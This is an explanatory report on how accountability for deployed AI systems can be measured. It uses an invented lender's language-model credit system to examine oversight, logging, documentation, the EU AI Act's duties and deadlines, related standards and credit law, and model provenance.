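# Measuring accountability for AI systems in use: oversight, traceability and documentation

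## What accountability means for an AI system in use, and what can be measured

Organisations use AI systems to screen job applicants, score borrowers, draft clinical notes and answer questions at public-service desks. When such a system contributes to a decision that harms someone, accountability means that a person or organisation must explain what happened, with evidence, to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Accountability depends on records. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued in *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020) that holding anyone accountable for a computer system requires accounts of how people built it and how it ran.

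Measuring accountability means finding out whether that arrangement exists around a particular system and whether it works. Some of this can be counted. For example, an auditor can check how many decisions an organisation can rebuild from its records, or plant errors and see how many the staff catch. It is harder to say whether such counts measure accountability, and the answer depends on what the word means.

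### The actor and the forum

Much of the writing on accountability for AI starts from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. The paper describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, parliament, auditor or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

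Giving an account in this sense is a duty, so an organisation that publishes what it likes, when it likes, is not doing it. Some scholars thought that reporting and debate were enough, but Bovens held that being held to account, unlike providing information as a courtesy, requires the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them. He still preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anybody but often secure redress, meaning correction, compensation or another remedy for the person harmed.

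*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) splits the accountability relationship into seven features, each with its own question, and illustrates them with a bank that uses AI to decide on loans.

| Feature | Question | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What for? | Granting a loan |
| Range | About what? | The algorithm that evaluates creditworthiness |
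| Agent | Who? | The bank |
| Forum | To whom? | The customer |
| Standard | According to what? | Whether the data discriminate |
| Process | How? | The customer requests an explanation |
| Implications | What follows? | Possibly a revised decision |

The list is useful mainly for exposing gaps. The claim "Our AI is accountable" fills in none of the right-hand column. The answers also depend on each other. If a banking supervisor replaces the customer, the standard, the process and the implications probably all change too. Bovens called this the problem of many eyes, in which one actor faces several forums that want different information and judge by different criteria.

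In an invented example, a lender of the same kind receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Its system uses a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text. The system reads each file and drafts a recommendation to approve or refuse, with reasons, and a loan officer makes the decision. Credit scoring is among the "high-risk" uses to which the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, attaches its detailed duties. Suppose 5% of the recommendations, or 500 a month, are wrong, meaning that they depart from what the lender's own rules require on the facts of the application. A real lender does not know how many recommendations are wrong or which ones, and this causes much of the difficulty in measuring accountability.

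### Transparency, explainability and liability

People often use these words as if they meant accountability. The lender could have any of them without it.

Transparency is the availability of information. If the lender describes its system and publishes the error rate on its website, nobody in particular has a duty to read the page, and a refused applicant who does read it cannot make the lender respond. Bovens objects to treating transparency as accountability because transparency need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. Accountability can also exist without transparency, since a supervisor could examine the lender in private, question its managers and order changes without publishing anything.

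Explainability is the ability to give understandable reasons for a model's output. The lender's software might show an applicant that a short employment history counted most against her. If she cannot contest that and nobody has to defend the use of the criterion, the lender has explained the decision but is not accountable for it. A forum can also demand that the lender justify relying on a model whose inner workings nobody can explain.

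Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty for harm. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove fault, so the lender's insurer could compensate an applicant and close the case before anyone had explained what went wrong. An ombudsman might instead get a full explanation and a corrected decision with no finding of liability.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) reports the common view that transparency and explainability are necessary for accountability but do not amount to it. The example of the closed-door supervisor qualifies this view slightly, since it suggests that information must reach the forum but not always the public.

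### Who can show what

Several parties are involved with the lender's system, and they hold different evidence. The table adapts a list from *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language-model applications.

| Party | Part in the lender's system | Evidence it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains the language model and decides when to release versions | Model card (a summary of the model's purpose, tests and limits), evaluation reports |
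| Application developer | Writes the prompts, connects the model to applicants' files, adds safeguards | Application logs, reasons for design choices, record of the documents retrieved |
| Deployer (the lender) | Sets policy, assigns roles, decides who may overrule the system | Governance policy, list of roles, audit trail |
| Reviewer (the loan officer) | Reads the draft and decides | Review record, sign-off |
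| Affected person (the applicant) | Lives with the decision | Complaint, account of the harm |
| Regulator | Inspects and enforces | Audit findings, sanctions, orders to report or repair |

"Provider" covers both of the first two rows when one sells a model and the other sells a finished system. The applicant and the regulator are on the forum's side. People in between can be on both sides at once. A manager, for example, questions the loan officer and answers to the board.

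Many organisations hold more than one role in the AI supply chain. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations that supply, finance, use or regulate AI, many of them in several roles. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the large model providers, so a small lender's chain of suppliers may not appear on it.

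### Many hands

The division of labour is less tidy than the table makes it look. Bovens described how many people work on a policy, and how those who shaped it often leave before anyone sees that it does not work. What an organisation does is then the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Because of this "problem of many hands", an outsider cannot tell who contributed what, or whom to question.

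The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, described the levels at which she saw it operate. No single person in a company is responsible for every development decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, some modules come from outside, and programs depend on other programs. Hardware can also fail, or the fault may lie where hardware and code meet. She named three further barriers to accountability: the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and of blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them.

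Kroll's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds into the flight, a subroutine that had no use after liftoff crashed because a number was too large for its format. The backup and the active copy of the software were running the same computation, so both failed, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million. The inquiry spread responsibility over programmers, designers, requirements engineers, test engineers and project managers. Many of them could have exposed the fault beforehand, and each had attended to their own part. No individual was directly answerable. Kroll thinks this was avoidable, since a different structure could have made named leaders answer for the whole.

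Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a decision, because developers build on models that other companies have already trained, each the work of many people. If the lender wrongly refuses someone, the cause may lie in the model's training data, a badly worded prompt, a payslip that the software failed to retrieve or a hurried loan officer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the usual dispute, in which the downstream firm blames a change in the supplier's model, the supplier blames the way the firm integrated it, and the records are too thin to settle the matter. Such disputes can arise without bad faith. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that suppliers tend to keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only from the combination of components, so nobody could have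 foreseen them before the system was in use.

Researchers disagree about how deep the problem goes. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) draw on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to argue that under some arrangements no one can be held accountable, however hard people try. One such case is nominal responsibility, where the person named on paper has no authority to intervene. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through pre-trained components as a technical challenge that people can address. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Nguyen and colleagues accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible, for example if a lender gives its loan officers the authority they lack.

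A forum can also hold the organisation to account as a single actor and leave it to deal with the individuals internally, which Bovens called corporate accountability. The lender then answers for all 500 wrong recommendations, whoever caused them, but it still needs evidence from its suppliers to find where the fault arose.

### A system that keeps changing

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant in March and the applicant complains in September. By then, the system that drafted the refusal may no longer exist. The model provider can change the model without changing its name, and the lender can rewrite prompts or change the documents that the system consults. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases of the underlying model in nineteen months. Of the nine model providers the paper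 examined, most published substantial safety documentation, but none published anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model in service was the one described in the documents.

Such changes can be large. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a 2023 measurement in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, with no change of version. The people working on a system also change, and Nguyen and colleagues found that accountability weakens as developers hand over their work. One of their interviewees wondered whether a developer who set a model's initial parameters is still accountable for it after the model has spent six months learning from new data in use. Without a record made at the time, the lender in September can describe only its current system.

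### Existence, quality and effect

Accountability is a relationship between people, so an assessor cannot measure it directly and has to choose something observable and argue that it is a valid proxy. This report groups the possible measures into three kinds. The grouping does not come from a standard or paper and is only meant to keep different claims separate. Existence measures show whether a record, role or procedure is in place, quality measures show whether it is complete, accurate and usable, and effect measures show whether it changes what happens.

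For the lender's loan officers, the existence measure is 100% if all 10,000 files carry an officer's signature. A quality measure would be based on whether the officers had the applicants' documents in front of them, enough time to read them and the authority to reject the draft. An effect measure would be the number of the 500 wrong recommendations they corrected, which could be zero even if every file were signed. A clerk can count signatures in an afternoon, but counting corrected errors requires someone to establish which recommendations were wrong. This probably partly explains why scorecards rely on existence measures. Abraham and Bucknall's 29-question scorecard largely records whether a given item appears in public documentation.

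### Validity and reliability

A measure is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that systematic error reduces validity and random error reduces reliability. It also summarises a framework from *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) that breaks validity into several tests. These include whether the measure covers all the relevant aspects of the concept, whether it predicts outcomes that should be related to the concept, and whether it agrees with other measures of the same concept.

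The signature count does badly on coverage because it includes nothing about a forum or consequences. It fails on prediction if signed files contain as many errors as unsigned ones. Agreement with other measures is the easiest test to pass for the wrong reason. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that indicators may agree because they share an institutional bias or a measurement convention. The lender's signature rate, training attendance and policy completeness might all be high because one compliance department prepares them all for the same audit. Combining them into an index would not help, because the meaning of the index would depend on the weights, and there is no statistical test for choosing them.

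A measure is reliable in practice if two assessors would give the same score. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a small trial in which two assessors rated the strength of security and governance safeguards from 0 to 3, in 30 instances. They agreed exactly on 60% and came within one level on 96.7%. Two people scoring at random on a four-level scale would come within one level of each other 62.5% of the time, so the second figure overstates how well the assessors agreed. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalised large disagreements. The assessors disagreed mostly where the only evidence was a written description, such as a document that mentioned scanning for vulnerabilities when nothing showed that the software enforced it.

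Agreement between raters can be better than that. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of annotators coded reports of AI evaluations and gave identical scores in 85.4% of 390 judgements. Their task was perhaps easier, since they judged what a report contained, not whether a practice was in force. Many instruments have no such figure. A single rater scored Abraham and Bucknall's providers, and a co-author then audited the evidence behind each score, but nobody scored the providers a second time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses whether Bovens's information, debate and judgement actually operate in AI governance arrangements, with an independent forum and demonstrated enforcement. This is much closer to measuring accountability than counting documents is, but it also relies on one analyst's reading.

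## What laws and standards require, and where they give a number

The EU AI Act is the most detailed statute on accountability for AI systems. Nearly all the numbers in it are lengths of time or sums of money, such as how long to keep a log, how soon to report a death or how large a fine can be. The Act does not set a minimum share of decisions that a deployer must be able to reconstruct, or of errors that its reviewers must catch. Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail, but most of them are still drafts.

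### When the European duties begin

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, hiring and biometric identification. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Some papers published in 2026, including the LAAF review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, wrongly treat these duties as already in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

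The legislators' stated reason was that standards and national authorities were not ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly gained time. That is about right for the duties in this section, since the articles on logs, human oversight, incident reports and explanations keep their old wording in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

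The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The articles on monitoring, incident reports and explanations are in a later chapter, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is in the postponed part. Until that article applies, the others probably don't cover any systems.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant start date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. According to a recital to the European Union regulation, a system counts as older if the first unit of its type and model went on sale or into use before that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no final deadline. So if the lender from the previous section starts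 using its system in November 2027, the system could stay outside these rules indefinitely, provided its design doesn't change significantly.

That proviso will be hard to check. A recital to the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. This definition is hard to apply to a system that never went through a conformity assessment. The lender also may not know about a change if the model provider swaps the underlying model but keeps its name.

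One relevant duty already applies, though the amendment weakened it. Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had to take measures on their staff's "AI literacy". The original article aimed at a sufficient level of literacy. The amended article requires only measures to support its development, and adds that nobody has to guarantee a specific level in any individual. An assessor can still count training sessions, but the law no longer specifies a result to compare them with.

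### Technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV of the Act lists the minimum contents under nine headings. They include a description of the system and how the provider developed it, the reasons for choosing its performance metrics, the risk management system, changes over the system's life and the plan for monitoring it in use. Small and medium-sized enterprises, and now slightly larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form that the Commission must produce.

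The provider must keep the documentation and the papers on its quality management system available to national authorities for ten years after the AI system goes on the market or into service. Importers must keep a copy of any certificate and the instructions for use for ten years, and a foreign provider's representative in the EU must keep the technical documentation for the same period.

The forum here is a public authority, normally the national financial supervisor if the lender is regulated. It can demand the documentation and the training and test data, but it can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge conformity and has exhausted other ways of checking. A refused applicant has no right to see any of this material. Before a credit-scoring system goes on sale, there may be no outside reader, because the provider does its own conformity assessment. Among the Annex III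 uses, only biometric systems can require assessment by an independent body.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring a performance figure. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act lets the provider choose the metric and requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A lender could therefore receive a figure of 95% from one supplier and 97% from another and be unable to compare them, because the suppliers tested different things.

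Article 83 lists seven kinds of "formal non-compliance", including a missing CE marking (the label by which a provider declares conformity), a missing registration in the EU database and unavailable technical documentation. These requirements are the easiest to enforce, because for most of them an inspector only has to check whether something exists. Meeting them may not be enough, since Article 82 lets an authority order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

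### Logs

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. For most systems, the Act does not specify which events to record. A log that stored only the time of each request and an error code might comply under a lenient reading of the article, but it would not help explain why the lender refused someone.

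Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, is the exception. Its logs must at least contain:

- the start and end, by date and time, of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

An assessor can check a log against this list in minutes, and no other high-risk use has one.

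Providers and deployers must each keep the automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under their control. If the model provider holds the record of what its model received and returned, the lender does not have to keep it.

Six months may be too short to cover even the earlier case of a refusal in March and a complaint in September. If the lender refused the loan on 10 March, the applicant complained on 20 September, and six months is the appropriate period, the lender may lawfully have deleted the log ten days before the complaint. A supervisor could argue that loans need a longer period because people often complain about them late, and the Act gives some support for this because six months is only a minimum. Regulated financial institutions must also keep these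 logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require longer. However, data protection law limits how long anyone may hold personal data without a good reason.

The two retention periods are also poorly matched. Three years after a disputed decision, an authority could still read how the provider designed the system, but the record of what the system did that day might have been deleted two and a half years earlier.

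### Human oversight

The Act divides this duty between provider and deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

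These are aims, and the Act gives no detection rate below which oversight stops being effective. Nor does it require the lender to find out its own rate. An authority might still argue that oversight is not effective if the lender's loan officers correct none of the 500 wrong recommendations they see each month, and the word "effectively" in Article 14 would support that argument.

The only number set for human review applies to remote biometric identification. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Union or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate, and one would expect much of the technology to be used in those fields. The requirement is also easy to meet without an independent second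 check, since two names in a log do not prove that the second person looked at anything except the first person's answer.

A separate rule covers police who run recorded images through such a system to find a particular suspect. They must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use.

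### Quality management, monitoring and incident reports

Article 17 requires providers to run a documented quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for building, testing and maintaining the AI system. One of its thirteen parts is "an accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. This is the only provider duty in the Act that mentions accountability as something to produce, and the required product is a document allocating roles. Whoever inspects the document has to judge how closely it matches the way the firm works.

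Article 25 of the Act addresses the problem of many hands by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this rule punishable by fines under the Act.

Once the system is in use, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The original Act required the Commission to set a mandatory template for that plan by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Plans from different providers will therefore be harder to compare, although the legislators presented the change as adding flexibility.

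Article 73 has the firmest numbers. A provider must report a serious incident to the authority as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within these limits:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

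The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The term "serious incident" includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as injuries and breakdowns, so a scoring system that unlawfully discriminated against applicants could count. The reporting deadline runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but such discrimination often appears only once someone compiles the statistics. A lender that never compiles them will have no late reports, so it will look better on a chart of reporting times than a competitor that searches thoroughly and sometimes reports after 16 days, one day late.

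### Explanation to the affected person

Most of the duties so far are owed to an authority, but Article 86 gives a right to the affected person. Someone subject to a decision based on the output of an Annex III system can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. Article 26 separately requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to an Annex III system. Without this notice, few would know to ask for an explanation.

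The article sets no deadline and no test for what counts as clear or meaningful. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. This limit probably matters a good deal for the lender, because the EU's consumer credit rules, described below, overlap with much of it.

### The fines, and the duties they miss

The maximum fine depends on the kind of breach. For companies, it is normally the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover.

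| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Duties of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain | €15 million | 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or assessment bodies | €7.5 million | 1% |

A lender with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million for failing to keep its logs. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million would be fined at most €600,000. The amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. EU institutions face a maximum fine of €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches.

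The middle row covers breaches of the deployer's duties under Article 26 and the provider's under Article 16, which in turn refers to documentation, logs and quality management. It does not name Articles 72, 73 or 86. An authority could still penalise poor monitoring or late incident reports through Article 17, which requires a provider's quality management system to include procedures for monitoring and incident reporting. There is no similar route for a deployer that refuses to explain a decision, so each member state sets the penalty for that.

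The rules are stricter where the Commission's AI Office supervises, which is mainly for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for very large online platforms. The AI Office can fine infringements of any applicable provision, and it can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a firm fails to cooperate or comply. Its power to impose them lapses five years after the infringement. The AI Office mostly does not supervise systems from financial institutions under financial supervision, so the lender's applicants gain little from these stricter rules.

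Records can also affect the size of a fine, because authorities must consider the technical and organisational measures the operator had in place, how far it cooperated and whether it reported the infringement itself. This gives firms a reason to keep good records, but also to produce records designed to impress the authorities.

### What the European standards would make checkable

The Act leaves much of its detail to harmonised standards. Providers do not have to follow them, but once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers.

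EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, is the first finished standard written for the Act, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* by CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations that prepared it. Publication alone did not create a presumption of conformity. Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited the standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

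The CEN-CENELEC standard is about Article 17 and is for providers, so the sentence "This standard changes everything" in CEN-CENELEC's announcement is an overstatement. A lender that only uses someone else's system gets no presumption of conformity from the standard, which also does not settle whether that system's logs or human oversight are adequate.

Two drafts cover those questions. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is prEN 18229-1, on logging, which went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards institute's edition of prEN 18229-3, on human oversight, issued on 7 August 2026. Both can still change, and neither creates a presumption of conformity. Their clauses show where the Act's general language might become something an assessor can test. The right-hand column below gives checks that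 would follow naturally from those clauses, not requirements quoted from the drafts.

| The Act's aim | What the draft has a clause on | What an assessor could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Log events relevant to risk | Identifying the events to log, and continually reassessing them | Whether the provider has a list of events with reasons, and when it last revised the list |
| Detect substantial modifications | Events that indicate one | Whether a change of model version leaves an entry in the log |
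| Keep logs | Storage, retention and protection | Whether staff can retrieve a five-month-old log, and whether anyone could have altered it |
| Let people intervene | The timeframe for reacting, and overload | Whether reviewers have as much time as the provider assumed |
| Keep reviewers aware of automation bias | Testing for automation bias | Whether anyone ran a test, and what it found |
| Let people override the system | Separate functions to disregard, override and reverse an output | Whether each function works when someone tries it |
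| Two separate biometric checks | The independence of reviewers | Whether the second reviewer can see the first one's answer |

The clause on testing for automation bias goes furthest beyond the wording of the Act, which requires only that reviewers be enabled to be aware of the problem. If the final version keeps the clause, providers that follow the standard will have to produce evidence about how people behave with the system. This would be a step from existence measures towards effect measures, though a test in the provider's laboratory might still be weak evidence of how loan officers behave when they are tired at work.

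The logging draft relies on other documents, including EN 18286, ISO/IEC 24970 (an international standard on AI system logging) and a draft on risk management. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a deliberate split in which the international standard supplies the technical content and the European logging draft connects it to the Act. Neither of these two was finished in June 2026, though ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by then. A provider that settles its logging design now, ahead of December 2027, is working from texts that may change.

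In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how standards bodies write the EU's AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters because an unelected committee may in practice decide what counts as an adequate log or an effective reviewer.

### Voluntary frameworks: NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

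The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary. It divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists outcomes under each. One outcome is that an organisation has defined, assessed and documented its processes for human oversight. The framework does not set a level of acceptable risk, so two lenders could both follow it even if one tolerated an error rate of 1% and the other 10%.

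ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and independent bodies can certify organisations against it. Its annex lists 38 controls. One requires the organisation to decide at which stages of an AI system's life cycle to record event logs, which must at least include the time when the system is in use. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing, so two certified organisations may follow rather different practices.

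Companies can easily confuse ISO/IEC 42001 with EN 18286, since both describe management systems for AI. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* compares the two for German firms that want to know which evidence counts under the Act. They differ legally because the EU has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard for the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help a provider organise its evidence, but it does not require an authority to presume that the provider complies.

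### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, while the European duties do not yet apply. Its category of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's high-risk systems and includes loan screening. Operators of such systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight and prepare to explain the system's results and main criteria as far as technically possible. They must also keep documents showing that they did this, and the implementing decree sets the retention period at five years.

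The maximum administrative fine under the Korean law is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. The fine applies only to a few specific failures, such as not telling users that they are dealing with AI or ignoring a corrective order. Poor oversight can therefore lead to a fine only if an authority notices it and orders a change, and the operator ignores the order. The law also sets no performance standard for reviewers.

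### Medical devices and consumer credit

Older rules for particular sectors are often more exact, though the limits they set are largely a matter of convention. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has the same three limits for incident reports as the AI Act: 15 days in general, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. In the United States, manufacturers normally have 30 calendar days to report a death, serious injury or relevant malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration, and five working days in some urgent cases. In December 2025, the Commission proposed lengthening the EU's general limit for devices to 30 days.

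European medical device makers must keep their technical documentation for ten years after the last device goes on the market, or fifteen for implants. The AI Act's ten-year period starts when the system itself goes on the market or into service. For incidents with AI-based devices, the AI Act requires a report only where the incident breaches fundamental-rights law, while injuries and deaths are reported under the device rules.

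Consumer credit law is the closest comparison for the lender. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, gives a creditor 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A consumer who is refused is entitled to the specific reasons, and a statement that she failed to meet the creditor's internal standards is not enough. The creditor must generally keep the records for 25 months, more than four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

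The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. An examiner can measure compliance by drawing a sample of refusals, checking the dates and comparing each stated reason with the record of the decision. This is straightforward for a conventional scorecard, which adds up points for income, debts and so on, but much harder for the lender's language model, because the reasons it generates may not be the ones that produced its recommendation.

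National laws implementing the EU's consumer credit directive, (EU) 2023/2225, had to apply from 20 November 2026, more than a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. If a creditor uses automated processing of personal data to assess an applicant, the applicant can ask for human intervention, which entitles her to an explanation of the assessment, a chance to state her view and a review of the decision. The directive sets no deadline for the review and no standard for the reviewer's independence.

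### The duties compared

The table lists these rules. "From 2027–28" means 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties on monitoring, incident reports and explanations are likely to have practical effect from those dates.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Binding? | Number, procedure or aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (AI Act, Arts 11 and 18) | Provider | National authorities, assessment bodies | From 2027–28 | Procedure, with a list of contents; number for retention: 10 years |
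| Ability to log events (Art. 12) | Provider | Authorities, deployer | From 2027–28 | Aim; fixed minimum contents only for remote biometric identification |
| Keeping logs (Arts 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Authorities | From 2027–28 | Number: at least 6 months |
| Design for human oversight (Art. 14) | Provider | Authorities, deployer | From 2027–28 | Aim |
| Competent reviewers (Art. 26) | Deployer | Authorities | From 2027–28 | Aim |
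| Double check of biometric matches (Art. 14) | Provider and deployer | Authorities | From 2027–28, with exceptions | Number: 2 people |
| Quality management (Art. 17) | Provider | Authorities | From 2027–28 | Procedure |
| Monitoring in use (Art. 72) | Provider | Authorities | From 2027–28 | Procedure |
| Incident reports (Art. 73) | Provider | Authorities | From 2027–28 | Number: 15, 10 or 2 days |
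| Explanation of a decision (Art. 86) | Deployer | Affected person | From 2027–28 | Aim, with no deadline |
| AI literacy (Art. 4) | Provider and deployer | Authorities | Yes | Aim, with no required level |
| EN 18286 | Providers that adopt it | Authorities | No, but gives a presumption of compliance | Procedure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Certification body, customers | No | Procedure |
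| NIST framework | Organisations that adopt it | No fixed forum | No | Aim |
| High-impact AI (South Korea) | Operators | Government, users | Yes, with a grace period for fines | Procedure; number for retention: 5 years |
| Medical device incidents (EU) | Manufacturer | Authorities | Yes | Number: 15, 10 or 2 days |
| Reasons for refusing credit (US) | Creditor | Applicant | Yes | Number: 30 days to notify, 25 months for records |
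| Human intervention in credit decisions (EU) | Creditor | Applicant | Yes, through national law | Procedure, with no deadline for the review |

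## Provenance: tracing the model, the data and the components

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a model, a dataset or another component. The AI Act's Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system to describe where the system's training data came from, but the Act does not prescribe a format for recording provenance. For the lender, provenance would show which model drafted a refusal in March, what that model was built from and which other components were used. Records of single outputs depend on this information, because a log entry that names a model is of little use if nobody knows what the name referred to that day.

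*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists the provenance of data, models and systems among its accountability metrics, but most of the catalogue's metrics have only yes-or-no answers. The lender could probably answer yes to all three provenance questions even if half the entries in its records were blank. More recent studies measure how much of the record is filled in.

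### Fixing the version

The record starts with a name that refers to only one version of the model. Some names, such as "deepseek-chat", are aliases for whatever the provider is currently serving, while others refer to a fixed version that the provider promises not to change. A developer can "pin" the application to a fixed version and log the date of every switch, so that the lender can later match a refusal on 10 March to a particular version. Prompts and lending rules need version numbers for the same reason.

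Providers retire old versions, even pinned ones, so by September the lender may know exactly which model drafted the refusal but be unable to run it. The lender also has to trust the provider not to change the model without changing its version number.

### Hashes and signatures

An assessor who has a file can use a cryptographic hash to check whether it has changed, instead of relying on the provider's word. An algorithm such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single number in a model produces a completely different one. If the developer recorded the hash in March, an assessor can recompute it in September and compare the two.

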